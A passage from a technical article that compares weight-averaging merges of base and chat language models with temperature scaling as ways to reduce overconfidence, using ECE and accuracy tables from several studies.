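The equal average was more accurate than both parents on GPQA, as it was on MMLU-Pro, though the GPQA margin was small enough to be chance. It was also better calibrated than the chat model on all three benchmarks. But the base model was the best calibrated on each one, and an error of 0.265 is still large.

Hu and colleagues call such merges Pareto-superior, which mainly means that they beat the chat model on both accuracy and calibration. Far fewer merges beat both the chat model and the base model on both measures. One merge of Llama 3.1 8B did so on MMLU-Pro, with 37.87% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.057. The chat model had 37.72% and 0.191, and the base model had 32.72% and 0.059. The merge's leads of 0.15 points in accuracy over the chat model and 0.002 in calibration error over the base model are too small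 to mean much.

Most of the improvement comes from lower confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, equal averaging lowered the Gemma 3 12B chat model's mean confidence on MMLU-Pro from about 93% to about 71%. The ECE fell by 0.268, and the gain in accuracy accounts for only 0.043 of that.

This also explains why averaging with the base model can help where a soup of models trained with different seeds did not. Those models were probably all overconfident in much the same way, but the base model doesn't have that error.

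A developer would probably want to keep the chat model's share high to preserve instruction following. The next table shows the results for a 90% share.

| Model | ECE on MMLU-Pro, chat model | ECE, 90% share | Instruction following, chat model | Instruction following, 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.533 | 0.430 | 77.1% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.478 | 0.341 | 80.6% | 77.6% |
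| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.451 | 0.277 | 71.4% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.064 | 73.0% | 39.2% |

The models that recovered the largest share of their calibration also lost the most instruction following. Llama became nearly as well calibrated as its base model, but it lost more instruction following than few developers would accept. Gemma 3 27B had the most attractive result, although it remained heavily overconfident.

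The choice of merging method made little difference. An equal-weight average of the Gemma 3 12B base and chat models had 44.0% accuracy on MMLU-Pro and an error of 0.266, almost the same as SLERP. Going beyond the chat model, by multiplying its difference from the base model by 1.2, lowered accuracy to 36.7% and raised the error to 0.565. The AI agents in the *Athanor* experiment used a similar multiplier to improve benchmark scores, so their final model would be worth testing for overconfidence.

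### Temperature scaling as a baseline

A much simpler way to reduce confidence is temperature scaling. The developer divides all the model's answer scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} ,$$

where $z_i$ is the score for answer $i$. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The developer chooses $T$ on held-out questions with known answers, which takes little computing once the model has answered them.

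In the example with an error of 0.125, suppose each question has two possible answers. A temperature of 2.6 turns 90% confidence into 70% and 60% into 54%. The accuracies were 70% and 55%, so the error falls to about 0.006. The highest-scoring answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. (A real test would choose the temperature on other questions.)

Hu and colleagues argue that merging is better than temperature scaling because scaling can't improve accuracy, needs labelled questions for each task, and doesn't improve open-ended writing. These are fair points. In one of their tests, on predicting how groups of people answer survey-style questions, the best merge scored 20.4, against 18.2 for the chat model and 7.7 for the base model. But they didn't measure temperature scaling, so their results don't show which method calibrates better.

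Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured both in *EpiCaR*. They trained small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on mathematical reasoning through three rounds of self-training. In each round, the model wrote solutions and then trained on those that reached the right answer. The researchers averaged each resulting model with its starting point in several proportions and reported the best result. Separately, they chose a temperature using 500 questions and tested it on others. The table gives the ECE of the models' yes-or-no judgements of their own answers.

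| Model | Before self-training | After | After, averaged with the start | After, with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.377 | 0.344 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.492 | 0.381 |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.111 | 0.102 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.240 | 0.154 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.190 | 0.117 |

Temperature scaling had a lower error than averaging in every row, even though the researchers had picked the best proportion for averaging. Using both was sometimes better than temperature scaling alone and sometimes worse.

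Most of these models were about as badly calibrated before self-training (first column) as after it, which is probably why mixing the starting model back in did so little. The larger Qwen model was slightly worse calibrated before self-training, and averaging raised its error. Hu and colleagues' base models were nearly perfectly calibrated, so averaging had much more calibration to recover. A developer should therefore measure the earlier checkpoint's calibration before expecting averaging to help.

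I would try temperature scaling first if calibration were the only aim. Its main weakness is that it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, for instance, it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. Adding a small second model can help with this. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss found that doing so improved AUROC for their image models but hardly changed ECE, because the models were already well calibrated after temperature scaling. Their greedy soup, made from 32 fine-tuned models, was more accurate than a single model and could answer more questions while staying 98% accurate. Pairing the soup with a small model improved both results further.

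Developers can also train for calibration directly. Ma, Wen and colleagues had the model write a confidence after each answer and rewarded the answer and the confidence separately. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method requires changing the training run, whereas a developer can average or rescale a finished model.

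### Missing tests

*EpiCaR* is the closest recent test of averaging on reasoning models, but its models learned by supervised self-training. No one seems to have published a calibration test of a soup of several reinforcement-learning runs. Such a soup might well stay overconfident, since every run rewards certainty in the same way.

Four developer reports describe averaging but give no calibration figures for it. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, SK Telecom credits its checkpoint average with better robustness and generalization. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* compares merges on loss and accuracy. The other two are Meta's report on Llama 3 and Google's on Gemma 3.

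The German-English results give indirect evidence about calibration. The best merge had almost the same loss and accuracy as the unmerged checkpoint, and loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so averaging late checkpoints probably had little effect on that base model's calibration.
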